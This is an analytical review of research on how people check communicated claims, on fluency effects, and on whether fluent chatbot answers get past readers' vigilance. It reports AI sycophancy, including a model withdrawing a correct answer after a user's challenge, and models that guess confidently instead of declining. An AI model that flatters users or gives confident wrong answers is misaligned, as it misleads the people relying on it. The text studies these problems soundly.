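# Fluent AI Testimony and Human Epistemic Vigilance

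## How people check what they are told, and why fluent statements seem true

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write grammatical, assured prose whether or not it is true, so readers who judge an answer by how it sounds may believe something false. Two lines of psychological research are relevant to how readers decide what to believe. One is on epistemic vigilance, the mental processes people use to assess whether communicated information is trustworthy. The other is on fluency, and includes the finding that people rate a statement as truer when it is easy to take in. The two developed largely separately, but Andrew Maynard, who studies technology and risk, has drawn on both to hypothesize that fluent AI text gets past people's vigilance.

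### Why hearers check, and how

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) sets out a theory of how people check what they are told. It starts from the fact that people depend on one another for much of what they know. Other people are, on the whole, mistaken no more often than oneself, and they know things one doesn't, so if honest error were the only danger, it might make sense to believe everybody. Deception is the bigger problem. Hearers want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the hearer and do best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. These aims often coincide, as when parents teach their children, but the interests of speakers and hearers rarely match exactly. If nobody checked anything, the harm from being misled could cancel the benefit of listening. Since people still talk and listen all the time, Sperber and colleagues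 infer that hearers adjust their trust well enough to make communication worthwhile for both sides on average.

A hearer has to understand a claim before judging it, and understanding already takes something that looks like trust. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Barbara, who has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy had thought of Joan as an underpaid junior academic. If he interpreted the reply to fit that belief, he would take it to mean that Joan has some money, as most people do, which would be pointless to say. He instead takes Barbara to mean that Joan is well off, because that would be worth knowing if it were true. To understand her, Andy provisionally treats Barbara as someone with something true to tell him. Sperber and colleagues call this a "stance of trust" and insist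 that it is tentative, since Andy can work out exactly what Barbara meant and still not believe her.

Whether a listener believes a speaker depends on vigilance. Sperber and colleagues suggest that an utterance may trigger two processes in parallel. One works out why the utterance would matter if it were true, while the other assesses whether to trust it. Either may inhibit the other or stop for lack of input. In the older flow-chart model, checking starts only after an earlier step has finished.

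They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians do not inspect everyone who comes towards them, but they track other people's paths, mostly without noticing, and become more alert when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. Pedestrians can trust each other because nearly everyone does the same. On this view, listeners similarly keep up a low, unconscious level of vigilance until something raises it.

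Part of checking a claim is source vigilance, which means assessing the speaker's competence (whether they have genuine information) and benevolence (whether they intend to share it). Both vary with the topic and the occasion. For example, one may trust Joan about Japanese prints, except when she is selling one. Tracking such detail takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression, which they form quickly. In a 2006 study by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, people judged faces in photographs. Their judgements of trustworthiness after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit, and the correlation for competence was 0.52. This is evidence that people look for signs of trustworthiness at once, but not that they read those signs correctly.

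Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind, and children become much more selective at about four. It is less clear how adults combine what they know about an informant's incentives and intentions. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) offers a formal model of this process but still describes the underlying mechanisms as poorly understood.

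Content vigilance is the checking of the claim itself. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe, but understanding it already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and Sperber and colleagues suggest that the hearer tests the claim against those. Suppose Lucy says that Gil is 22, and the hearer had thought Gil was a doctor. The hearer notices the conflict while understanding her, because they know how long medical training takes. They must then trust either Lucy or their belief about Gil a little less. If the source seems unreliable, like a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner, the hearer simply rejects the claim. If the source is reliable and the prior belief is only a loose guess, as when Gil himself states his age, the hearer corrects the belief. When both the source and the prior belief seem solid, the hearer usually has to stop and think.

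A speaker who expects resistance can also argue for a conclusion from premises the hearer already accepts. The hearer then has a reason to agree that does not depend on trusting the speaker. The content check is therefore only as good as the beliefs the hearer recalls while understanding the claim. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has very few beliefs that a false claim could contradict, and must judge the source instead.

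### Whether people believe first and check later

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people automatically accept what they understand and can reject it only afterwards. In one experiment, they told participants that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed shortly by the signal TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, the experimenters distracted them while they were processing the signal. If acceptance comes first, people who fail to take in the word FALSE should still believe the sentence. Distracted participants did later tend to remember false sentences as true.

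Sperber and colleagues reject Gilbert's conclusion because of the materials used. Learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for someone with no stake in Hopi vocabulary. Vigilance takes effort, and such a person had no reason to make it. Asked later to guess, they may well answer "true", since somebody did assert the sentence. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov ran otherwise similar experiments with statements whose falsity could matter to the reader. For example, if "Patrick is a good father" is false, a good deal follows about Patrick. With such statements, the automatic acceptance no longer appeared. Gilbert's position also has a logical problem. If people trust by default and check only when circumstances call for it, they need a way to notice those circumstances, which already requires vigilance.

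The accept-first view still has defenders, who call it "Spinozan" after the philosopher Spinoza. *Belief*, a recent philosophical defence, cites evidence that people use information they accepted under mental load as a premise in later inferences, as they would a belief but not a mere guess. The Hasson result makes it hard to maintain that people automatically accept every kind of statement. But neither defenders nor critics of the view expect readers to scrutinise a claim much when it makes no difference to them.

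### How well the checking works

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian raised a different objection in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013). He accepted that people look out for deception but argued that they are not good at catching it. In the experiments he relied on, people typically watch videotaped statements by strangers and say who is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that they use the wrong cues. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. But of 46 studies of this, five found that liars averted their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found the reverse, and 35 found no relationship.

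Even the small margin by which people beat chance at detecting lies may owe little to their skill. Michaelian adopts an explanation from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who compared lie detection to a true-false test with ten easy questions and ninety impossible ones. Everyone answers the ten correctly, guesses the rest and scores about 55, whatever their ability. Similarly, a few liars may be so transparent that almost anyone would catch them, while the others may give no usable sign that they are lying.

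Michaelian also reviewed the evidence from studies of children and found it weaker than it looks. The experimenters had usually told the child that a puppet was a liar, or had let the child watch it get things wrong. This made the task much easier than spotting a liar without such help.

If hearers are so poor at detecting lies, something else must keep communication reliable. Michaelian argues that most speakers are honest most of the time. Lying is hard because a liar has to suppress the truth, keep a story coherent and watch the listener for signs of doubt. It also hurts liars emotionally if they were brought up to think it wrong, and socially if they are found out.

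Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that speakers are honest largely because of hearers' vigilance. The 2010 paper had already mentioned that vigilance narrows the range of situations in which lying benefits the speaker. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as vigilance. Michaelian means detection in real time and excludes cases where someone discovers a lie later from physical evidence or a third party. Yet in his own account, later discovery is part of what makes lying risky. If it counts as vigilance, Sperber's position looks much stronger, and the 54% figure is weaker evidence against it.

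The exchange also leaves out competence, the other half of source vigilance. Michaelian confined his argument to honesty and left competence open, although he suspected that vigilance contributes little there either. His figures are therefore little evidence of how well people judge whether an honest source knows what it is talking about. The two sides also disagree about how much effort it takes to check content. Michaelian thinks coherence checks take a lot of effort and so must be rare, whereas Sperber and colleagues think comprehension already does most of the processing these checks need.

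Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has since argued that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021) notes that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to move large groups. He gave further evidence in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. When people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's estimate, they move on average only a third of the way towards it. If the two can talk, the better-informed one has more influence. Good arguments change people's minds even when they started with a strong wrong intuition. On Mercier's reading of the research, tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds rather than becoming credulous. He cites the attempts to indoctrinate prisoners during the Korean War, which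 combined hunger, beatings and lack of sleep with hours of Maoist teaching and produced almost no converts.

Mercier argues that many popular false beliefs, which seem like obvious counterexamples to his view, are "reflective", meaning that people profess them sincerely but rarely act on them. Someone who says that an all-powerful intelligence agency murders its enemies, yet shows no fear of it, does not hold that belief the way they would hold the belief that a desk is in their path. People are less vigilant about reflective beliefs because these beliefs have little effect on their lives.

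This is good evidence against the idea that people believe whatever they hear, but most of it comes from situations that make scepticism easier. Viewers of an advertisement suspect a conflict of interest, prisoners of war know who their captors are, and people in the Nile experiments already have their own estimate. Mercier's account gives less reason to be confident that readers will be vigilant when they have no prior opinion and see no motive to mislead.

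### What fluency does to judgements of truth

Sperber and colleagues do not discuss fluency or consider whether ease of reading affects belief. They mention quick impressions of trustworthiness, and near the end they ask why people rely on Google's ranking of pages without knowing how it works. Research on fluency and belief belongs to a separate tradition, in which the word "fluency" has several meanings.

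A text is linguistically fluent when it is grammatical, well organised and free of hesitation. Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a statement. The two often go together, but a well-written sentence is hard to process in pale yellow type, and a clumsy slogan becomes easy to process when people hear it many times. Schwarz (2020) also separates perceptual fluency, which depends on things like how long a stimulus stays in view, from the ease of understanding what the stimulus means.

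Psychologists often use the term "fluency heuristic" for treating ease of processing as a sign that a statement is true. In 2008, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave the term a narrower meaning, based on how quickly people retrieve things from memory. A person who recognises two cities and has to say which is larger picks the one whose name comes to mind faster. This rule compares two objects on some quantity and does not concern the truth of statements.

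Statements can seem truer simply because they are easier to read. In the classic demonstration, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white screen, some in blue or red, which stand out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Since the colour of the type has no bearing on where a city is, the difference must come from how easy the statements were to read.

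The effect of presentation was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). Repetition has a larger effect. People rate statements they have met before as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated its size at about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, but repetition also makes them familiar, and familiarity may separately make them seem truer. Anyone arguing that fluency leads to belief should keep the two figures separate, because the larger one comes from repetition, not presentation.

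In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement raised its truth ratings even among people who could give the right answer. Participants read a set of statements, then rated the truth of those statements mixed with new ones, and also took a test of whether they knew the relevant facts. One of the falsehoods was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Fazio and colleagues call the failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". A higher rating is not the same as full belief, but the result is a problem for content vigilance, which is supposed to work by comparing new claims with background beliefs. Either reading the statement did not bring to mind what people knew about saris, or the conflict was too weak to outweigh the sense of ease.

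Easy text may invite quick acceptance, but the related claim that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully has not replicated, at least for fonts and reasoning problems. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave students three short problems that have a tempting wrong answer, and reported that students who read them in a faint, hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues later pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015). They found that the difficult fonts slowed readers slightly but had no effect on the number of correct solutions. It therefore isn't safe to assume that rougher-looking text would make readers more critical.

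None of this shows that relying on fluency is foolish. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach asked in 2010 when it is justified, and answered with Bayes' theorem: ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth provided that most of the statements a person has been exposed to are true. A statement tends to feel easy because the reader has met it before. If most of what the reader has met before is true, then most of what feels easy for that reason is true as well. How much a feeling of ease should change someone's mind can be written in terms of odds:

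P(true | easy) / P(false | easy) = [P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

The last term is the odds that the statement is true before considering how easily it reads, and the term in square brackets before it measures what ease adds. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones feel easy, the ratio is 1.5, so even odds become three to two, or a 60% chance of being true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency*, found that people can even learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood when an experiment pairs the two, although this is harder when the ease comes from repetition than from colour contrast. The habit therefore seems to respond to experience, as it should, because the value of the cue depends on the surroundings. Where false statements read as easily as true ones, the ratio falls to 1, and a reader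 who still takes ease as a sign of truth gains nothing by it.

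## The argument that fluent AI text bypasses these checks

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposed that chatbots can bypass epistemic vigilance without deceiving anybody. A chatbot's fluency is real, because a language model writes grammatical text on any subject. Its helpfulness is real too, since developers train it to give answers that people rate highly, and it has no commission to earn or election to win. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but, in an LLM, are not the evidence of knowledge or goodwill that they would be in a person. In his version of the Trojan horse, nothing is hidden, and people lower their guard because of what they can plainly see. If he is right, readers accept a claim without good reason because nothing about its source put them on alert.

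People already discount claims that take no effort to make, such as a company calling its own product the best. Maynard argues that this defence may not work on LLMs, because a page of technical prose looks as though somebody had to learn the subject to write it. Advertisers also have an obvious motive, and noticing it often makes people sceptical. In 1994 the consumer researchers Friestad and Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn about such motives and tactics, and Maynard suspects that people don't apply it to a conversation presented as help. A chatbot also responds to the reader's own question, which would take a person some effort, while an advertisement is the same for everyone.

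Maynard calls the framework "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming" and says nobody has tested it directly. He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people fail to check advice they know comes from a machine. He suggests that people judge a chatbot with the same habits they use to judge each other, even when they know it is a machine.

### Four mechanisms

Maynard describes four mechanisms that he expects to operate together. One is that fluency is no longer a sign of understanding. People usually have to know a complicated subject fairly well before they can talk about it smoothly, but a model writes an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. He supports this with research on processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. That research fits less well than he implies, because the fluency that takes a human speaker effort is linguistic. The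 experiments he cites on this point varied how often people had seen a statement, not how well it was written.

Another mechanism involves warmth and competence, two basic qualities people look for in each other. Someone who is both kind and articulate seems like an expert who wants to help. But kindness takes attention from a person, and a human expert's knowledge has limits. A doctor who refers a question to a cardiologist shows that she knows hers. A chatbot can be endlessly warm without effort, and Maynard says it writes just as confidently about subjects where its training data was thin.

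People may also hand over the checking itself by asking a chatbot whether an argument is good or whether to trust a source. Someone who asks only for a fact still has to judge the answer. Maynard worries that people who often hand over their judgment will get out of the habit of evaluating things.

The remaining mechanism is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. It arises when developers train a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found that raters sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. *Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) gives a small example using the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles appear to differ in size. Mishra showed the chatbot Claude an altered version in which one circle really was larger, and Claude correctly said so. When he asked whether this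 wasn't the Ebbinghaus illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were the same size. A person's apology would suggest that they had looked again. Mishra thinks the model had simply produced the kind of text that usually follows a challenge.

Maynard treats sycophancy as flattery that readers fail to notice, but it is also a problem for content vigilance. If a false answer agrees with what the reader already believes, comparing it with those beliefs will not expose the error.

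### Testing the premises

One can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fluency, confidence, helpfulness and the lack of any visible self-interest make readers doubt a claim less.
2. In people these traits are costly, so they tend to go with knowledge or goodwill.
3. LLMs display them whether or not what they write is true.
4. Readers do not correct for this difference.

Conclusion: readers believe LLM text more than its accuracy warrants.

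Even if these traits do lower doubt about the source, readers can still check the content. Most people who know where Canberra is will notice if a chatbot writes that it is in New Zealand, however fluent the text. People do not always use what they know, as the sari experiment showed, but the argument is still much stronger for subjects readers know little about. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) makes a parallel argument and adds that AI text may evade content checks by imitating scientific writing. That could sway readers who take technical vocabulary as evidence, but it would not remove a contradiction with something they firmly believe.

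The first premise also relies on a disputed idea about acceptance. Maynard writes that people look for reasons to doubt a claim rather than reasons to trust it, and may accept it by default when they find none. Mishra goes further and calls belief the mind's default state. Sperber and colleagues, whose theory Maynard builds on, reject acceptance by default. Their view resembles Maynard's in that hearers come to accept a claim only if vigilance turns up no reason to doubt it, but on their account the hearer has then checked the claim and found nothing wrong. The hearer could treat the lack of a known author or a track record as a reason for doubt, in which case fluent text from an unfamiliar source need not pass the check.

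As for the second premise, fluency and warmth are only rough guides to knowledge and goodwill in people. Con artists are fluent and warm, and practised speakers can talk smoothly about things they don't understand. Maynard gives no figures for how closely fluency correlates with knowledge in human speakers, though the argument depends on that correlation. If it is weak, people who judge speakers by fluency were already mistaking it for knowledge before chatbots existed.

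Marcus Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, gives a better reason to think that these traits carry information in people. A human speaker who sounds certain loses reputation over time if the claims turn out wrong. Even a con artist, who may lose nothing by talking smoothly, suffers when caught. Kubsch, who works on science education, uses this to answer Hugo Mercier's evidence that people are hard to fool. He accepts that evidence for human speakers but thinks it does not carry over to LLMs, because they have no reputation at stake in any particular answer.

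The third premise is too sweeping, because models differ in how often they decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and carries no penalty for declining. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining. The firm reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Maynard writes that LLMs have no native equivalent of the expert who knows where their knowledge ends, but a model that guesses so rarely has at least a good substitute. The premise still holds in a narrower form, which is that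 a model's wrong answers may be as polished as its correct ones.

Maynard accepts that it is an open question whether readers correct for this. He notes that people learned to be suspicious of advertising over the twentieth century and might learn to be suspicious of AI too. He also expects the mechanisms he proposes to weaken when people have been warned about an AI, face a high-stakes decision, have often seen it fail, know the subject well or are comparing it with other sources. That leaves casual questions on unfamiliar subjects as the main worry. He is more pessimistic about fluency, saying that its effect persists despite explicit warnings. But the 2017 paper he cites for this, by Nadarevic and Aßfalg, is subtitled "Warnings reduce the repetition-based truth effect".

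Ignoring an LLM's fluency ought to be easier than spotting a liar, because readers only have to remember what wrote the text and give its polish no weight, without finding any telltale sign in it. Deciding how far to trust the answer without relying on fluency is harder, because readers need to know how often the model is wrong, and many errors go unnoticed. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, report that students know chatbots make things up but generally don't know how often. They also mention cases in which students would have done better by trusting a chatbot more.

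### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose human speakers are right 60% of the time, and are fluent in 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. Before a listener considers fluency, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Fluency is four times as common among right answers, so

odds that a fluent answer is right = (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 6

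This is a probability of 86%. By the same method, a halting answer has only a 27% chance of being right.

Now take a model that is also right 60% of the time but always fluent. Its fluency is equally common in right and wrong answers, so the probability stays at 60%. A reader who keeps the old habit will still put it at 86%, and will never get the halting answer that would have served as a warning. The overestimate shrinks as the model improves:

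| Share of the model's answers that are right | Reader's estimate under the old habit | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 26 points |
| 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | none |

An error of 3.7 points is much smaller, though it could still matter to someone who relies on many answers, because they would expect about one mistake in 77 answers and get one in 20.

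The figures in the table are for readers who know how accurate the model is and then add something for fluency. Readers who wrongly assumed that the 95% model was no more accurate than a human speaker would trust it too little, because they would start from 60% and reach only 86% after adding the usual amount for fluency.

How often a model declines to answer makes a large difference to how reliable its answers are. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. If the first answers 59% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the others, 72% of the answers it gives are right. If the second answers only 4% of the remaining questions wrongly, 97% of its answers are right. Both may write equally well, but readers who habitually trust fluent writing will be misled far more often by the first model.

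Readers who cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a text have a harder problem, because to correct for the model they have to trust fluent people less as well. If half the texts they see come from the human speakers and half from the always-fluent model, and both are right 60% of the time, a fluent text has a 69% chance of being right.

Maynard claims that even a perfectly accurate AI could pose a risk. The four premises do not support this claim, since nobody can overestimate the accuracy of a source that is always right. Maynard instead argues that people may stop evaluating what they read and carry that habit over to less accurate sources. Kubsch similarly argues that readers who believe a correct answer only because it sounded authoritative will accept the next confident answer too, whether or not it is right.

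This may be true, but it needs separate evidence, such as a finding that people who have used a reliable model get worse at catching errors elsewhere. Maynard cites a 2025 study of 666 people in which Gerlich found that heavier users of AI were less disposed to critical thinking, but he points out that less critical people may simply be drawn to AI. He also grants that bypassing the checks can be beneficial, as when someone who could not afford a lawyer gets sound legal information.

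### Judging an imagined author

Kubsch shares the concern about fluent text but explains the problem differently. He argues that in a plain chat window, readers exercising source vigilance have nothing real to examine, because there is no speaker with interests, a reputation or a record of being right. The answer draws on more texts than the model could list, and no particular person vouches for it. Citations help, but an invented reference looks the same as a genuine one.

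Kubsch thinks that readers still judge the source, by imagining an author based on the tone of the answer and their own ideas of what an expert is like. Readers who think of science as technical and settled may imagine an authority they have no standing to question. Readers from communities that science has harmed may imagine somebody they should distrust, and reject a good answer because of its tone. Kubsch's argument therefore allows for too little trust as well as too much, whereas Maynard's predicts too much.

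Some evidence suggests that conversation alone can make people treat an object as if it were a person. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box later turned left or right, the infants looked the same way, as they would with a person. In another study they cite, people who saw a chatbot as more humanlike also found it more trustworthy. This was a correlation, so it does not show that seeing the chatbot as humanlike caused the trust.

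Readers have more to check than Kubsch claims. Models have names, makers and track records, and firms such as Artificial Analysis publish test results that readers can use much as they would use an encyclopaedia's reputation. But an average score doesn't show which answers are wrong, so readers have to examine the content to find out.

Kubsch illustrates how this can fail with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. The ball loses height because some of its energy turns into heat and sound as it deforms against the floor. If the AI says that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will object at once. Suppose it says instead that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates a little of its kinetic energy. This is also wrong, because gravity restores on the way down all the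 kinetic energy it removed on the way up, but the error doesn't contradict anything that immediately comes to mind. The student may sense that something does not fit and still accept the answer because the terminology is impressive.

To describe such failures, Kubsch borrows two terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse how people tell one kind of thing from another. Sensitivity is how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones, and depends on what the reader knows. The criterion is how readily the reader accepts claims in general. The standard measure of sensitivity is

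d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. To take invented figures, suppose one reader accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, while another accepts 84% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 1. They are equally good at telling true from false, but the second reader has a laxer criterion.

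The distinction affects how to test Maynard's hypothesis. If people accept more false claims when the text is polished, they may have become worse at telling true from false, or they may just be accepting more of everything. An experiment that uses only false claims cannot distinguish between these explanations. The two problems also have different remedies. A general warning about AI might lead readers to believe fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths, while better knowledge of the subject would help them reject falsehoods without rejecting truths.

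Kubsch proposes to measure both quantities by having students do science with an AI partner whose output contains planted errors. Each error would contradict something the student demonstrably knows, and nobody would ask the students to look for mistakes. He has published the design but no results yet.

### Whether sophisticated users are more vulnerable

Maynard also speculates that capable and educated people may be more open to AI influence than others, which he calls the "intelligent user trap". They tend to use AI more and may be too sure that they would notice a problem. An expert programmer might catch every invented function name and still miss how the AI has shaped their view of the task. Someone who works with an AI all day may come to treat its output as part of their own thinking and stop checking it the way they would check a stranger's claim.

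Clever people are also good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Maynard cites a 2017 study by Kahan and colleagues in which more numerate people were more politically polarised, because they used their skill selectively to support the conclusions they preferred. But people already cared about those conclusions, and they may feel much less need to defend something a chatbot recently suggested.

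Most of the evidence on expertise suggests the opposite. Kubsch cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which people with little expertise in a task followed AI advice more and relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a 2025 study by Dogru and Krämer, experts trusted AI less and discounted even sound advice. Survey evidence also indicates that people with more schooling are more likely to check AI answers before accepting them. Maynard himself lists expertise as a likely protection and grants that heavy use might teach people when to trust an AI.

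"Sophisticated" can mean several things here, and they may have opposite effects. Knowing a subject should improve a reader's sensitivity, while confidence in one's own judgement might loosen the criterion for accepting claims. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* proposes that people who recognise the limits of their knowledge start scrutinising claims sooner. If so, overconfident people would be most at risk, regardless of intelligence.

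The argument from heavier use is that people who use AI more can absorb more errors in total, even if they are less likely to believe each one. Suppose a novice meets ten errors and believes 30% of them, while an expert who uses AI all day meets a hundred and believes 10%. The expert is the better judge but ends up with ten false beliefs, compared with the novice's three. Those ten may also do more harm because, as Kubsch notes, when a knowledgeable person trusts an AI too much, their expertise makes its errors more credible.

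## Automation bias and experiments on belief in AI answers

Psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines for decades before chatbots, often focusing on aircraft cockpits. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described two errors that make up automation bias. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the aid failed to flag. In both cases, they do not check the situation independently. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts make these errors, and that training does not prevent them.

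Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both errors in 1999 in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was usually but not always right. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and participants without it did better at monitoring. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

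### How automation bias differs from bypass

Maynard distinguishes automation bias, in which people fail to check a machine, from bypass, in which they trust a chatbot as they would a person. The difference is clearest in errors of omission, such as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded. Fluent text cannot have caused that error, because there was no text. When a machine gives wrong advice, however, both explanations predict that people will follow it.

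An experiment could separate automation bias from a bypass of vigilance by giving people the same wrong answer in different styles. If a bare readout misleads as many people as a warm, well-written explanation, then style plays no part and automation bias is enough to explain the result. If the warm version misleads more people, even though everyone knows that both come from a machine, something like bypass is probably occurring.

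Maynard suggests testing whether hedges and hesitations make AI text less credible, which would serve the same purpose. He also suggests testing whether fluency makes AI text more credible than equally fluent human text. The results of this second test would be harder to interpret, because people who judge chatbots the way they habitually judge each other should give both texts the same credit for fluency.

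### Experiments that vary a chatbot's style

*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026) used a similar design with 462 working adults. Participants made six judgements comparing populations, and each time an AI recommended the answer they had not chosen. For one group, the AI also acknowledged their perspective, called their first answer understandable and tailored the recommendation to it. The other group got the same recommendation without the sympathy.

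When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, the sympathetic version raised the odds of their switching to its answer by about 50% (an odds ratio of 1.51). If 20% of people switched after the neutral message, about 27% would switch after the sympathetic one. Both groups knew they were dealing with an AI, so a general habit of not checking machines doesn't explain the difference.

The sympathetic version also made participants more likely to accept correct advice, with an odds ratio of 1.80, which did not differ significantly from the ratio for wrong advice. Participants seem to have become more willing to accept advice in general, with no clear loss of ability to tell good advice from bad. The experiment can't confirm this, because the AI was right only when the participant had been wrong. It also can't show whether the sympathy or the level of detail mattered, since the sympathetic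 messages were somewhat more elaborate. Mizrak and colleagues add that the term "automation bias" describes a pattern of behaviour, while feeling understood is one possible cause of it. Bypass and automation bias can therefore occur together.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on how conversational style affects the credibility of false health advice. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared list and received a wrong answer, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One answer was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got more conversational answers found them more credible. The style also weakened what the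 researchers call the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

This is what we would expect from Maynard's argument, although McVerry doesn't report the size of the effect. Because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether participants became worse at telling true answers from false ones or more willing to accept any answer. Participants also picked their question from a list, so they may have had little reason to care whether the answer was true, as with the Hopi vocabulary in Gilbert's experiments.

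Researchers in the Netherlands came closer to testing fluency itself. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The eloquent chatbot's language made up for whatever it lost by being wrong, so people may have noticed the errors, and an eloquent chatbot that was also right might have scored higher still. Eloquent and curt answers also differ in more than fluency. A curt answer can be grammatical and free of hesitation, so people may have been responding to its length or lack of politeness.

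Simple wording may also affect belief. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites a comparison of summaries of scientific papers in which readers found the scientists more credible when GPT had written the summary, largely because it used simpler language. A human summary written as simply would presumably have the same effect.

Few of these experiments measured how well people tell true claims from false ones. In one that did, also cited by Jaidka and Cai, people in the United States and India explored political information through a chatbot or a static list of results. Chatbot users reported more confidence and larger gains in knowledge, but those whose chatbot ran on a search system built with GPT-4o became less accurate at distinguishing misinformation. The chatbot format may not be the cause, because that system also retrieved less relevant and more controversial material.

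### What happens when a wrong answer is available

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to an AI answer stops people from admitting ignorance. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult the model, and in the last experiment its answer appeared without their asking.

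The table shows the share of questions participants declined to answer. In the paid versions, they earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
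| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853 people, AI answer automatic) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people who had it got 9.2%, or about 1.7 and 0.6 of the six questions. The AI therefore led each person, on average, to miss about one question they would otherwise have got right. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 on a 100-point scale without the AI and 76 with it.

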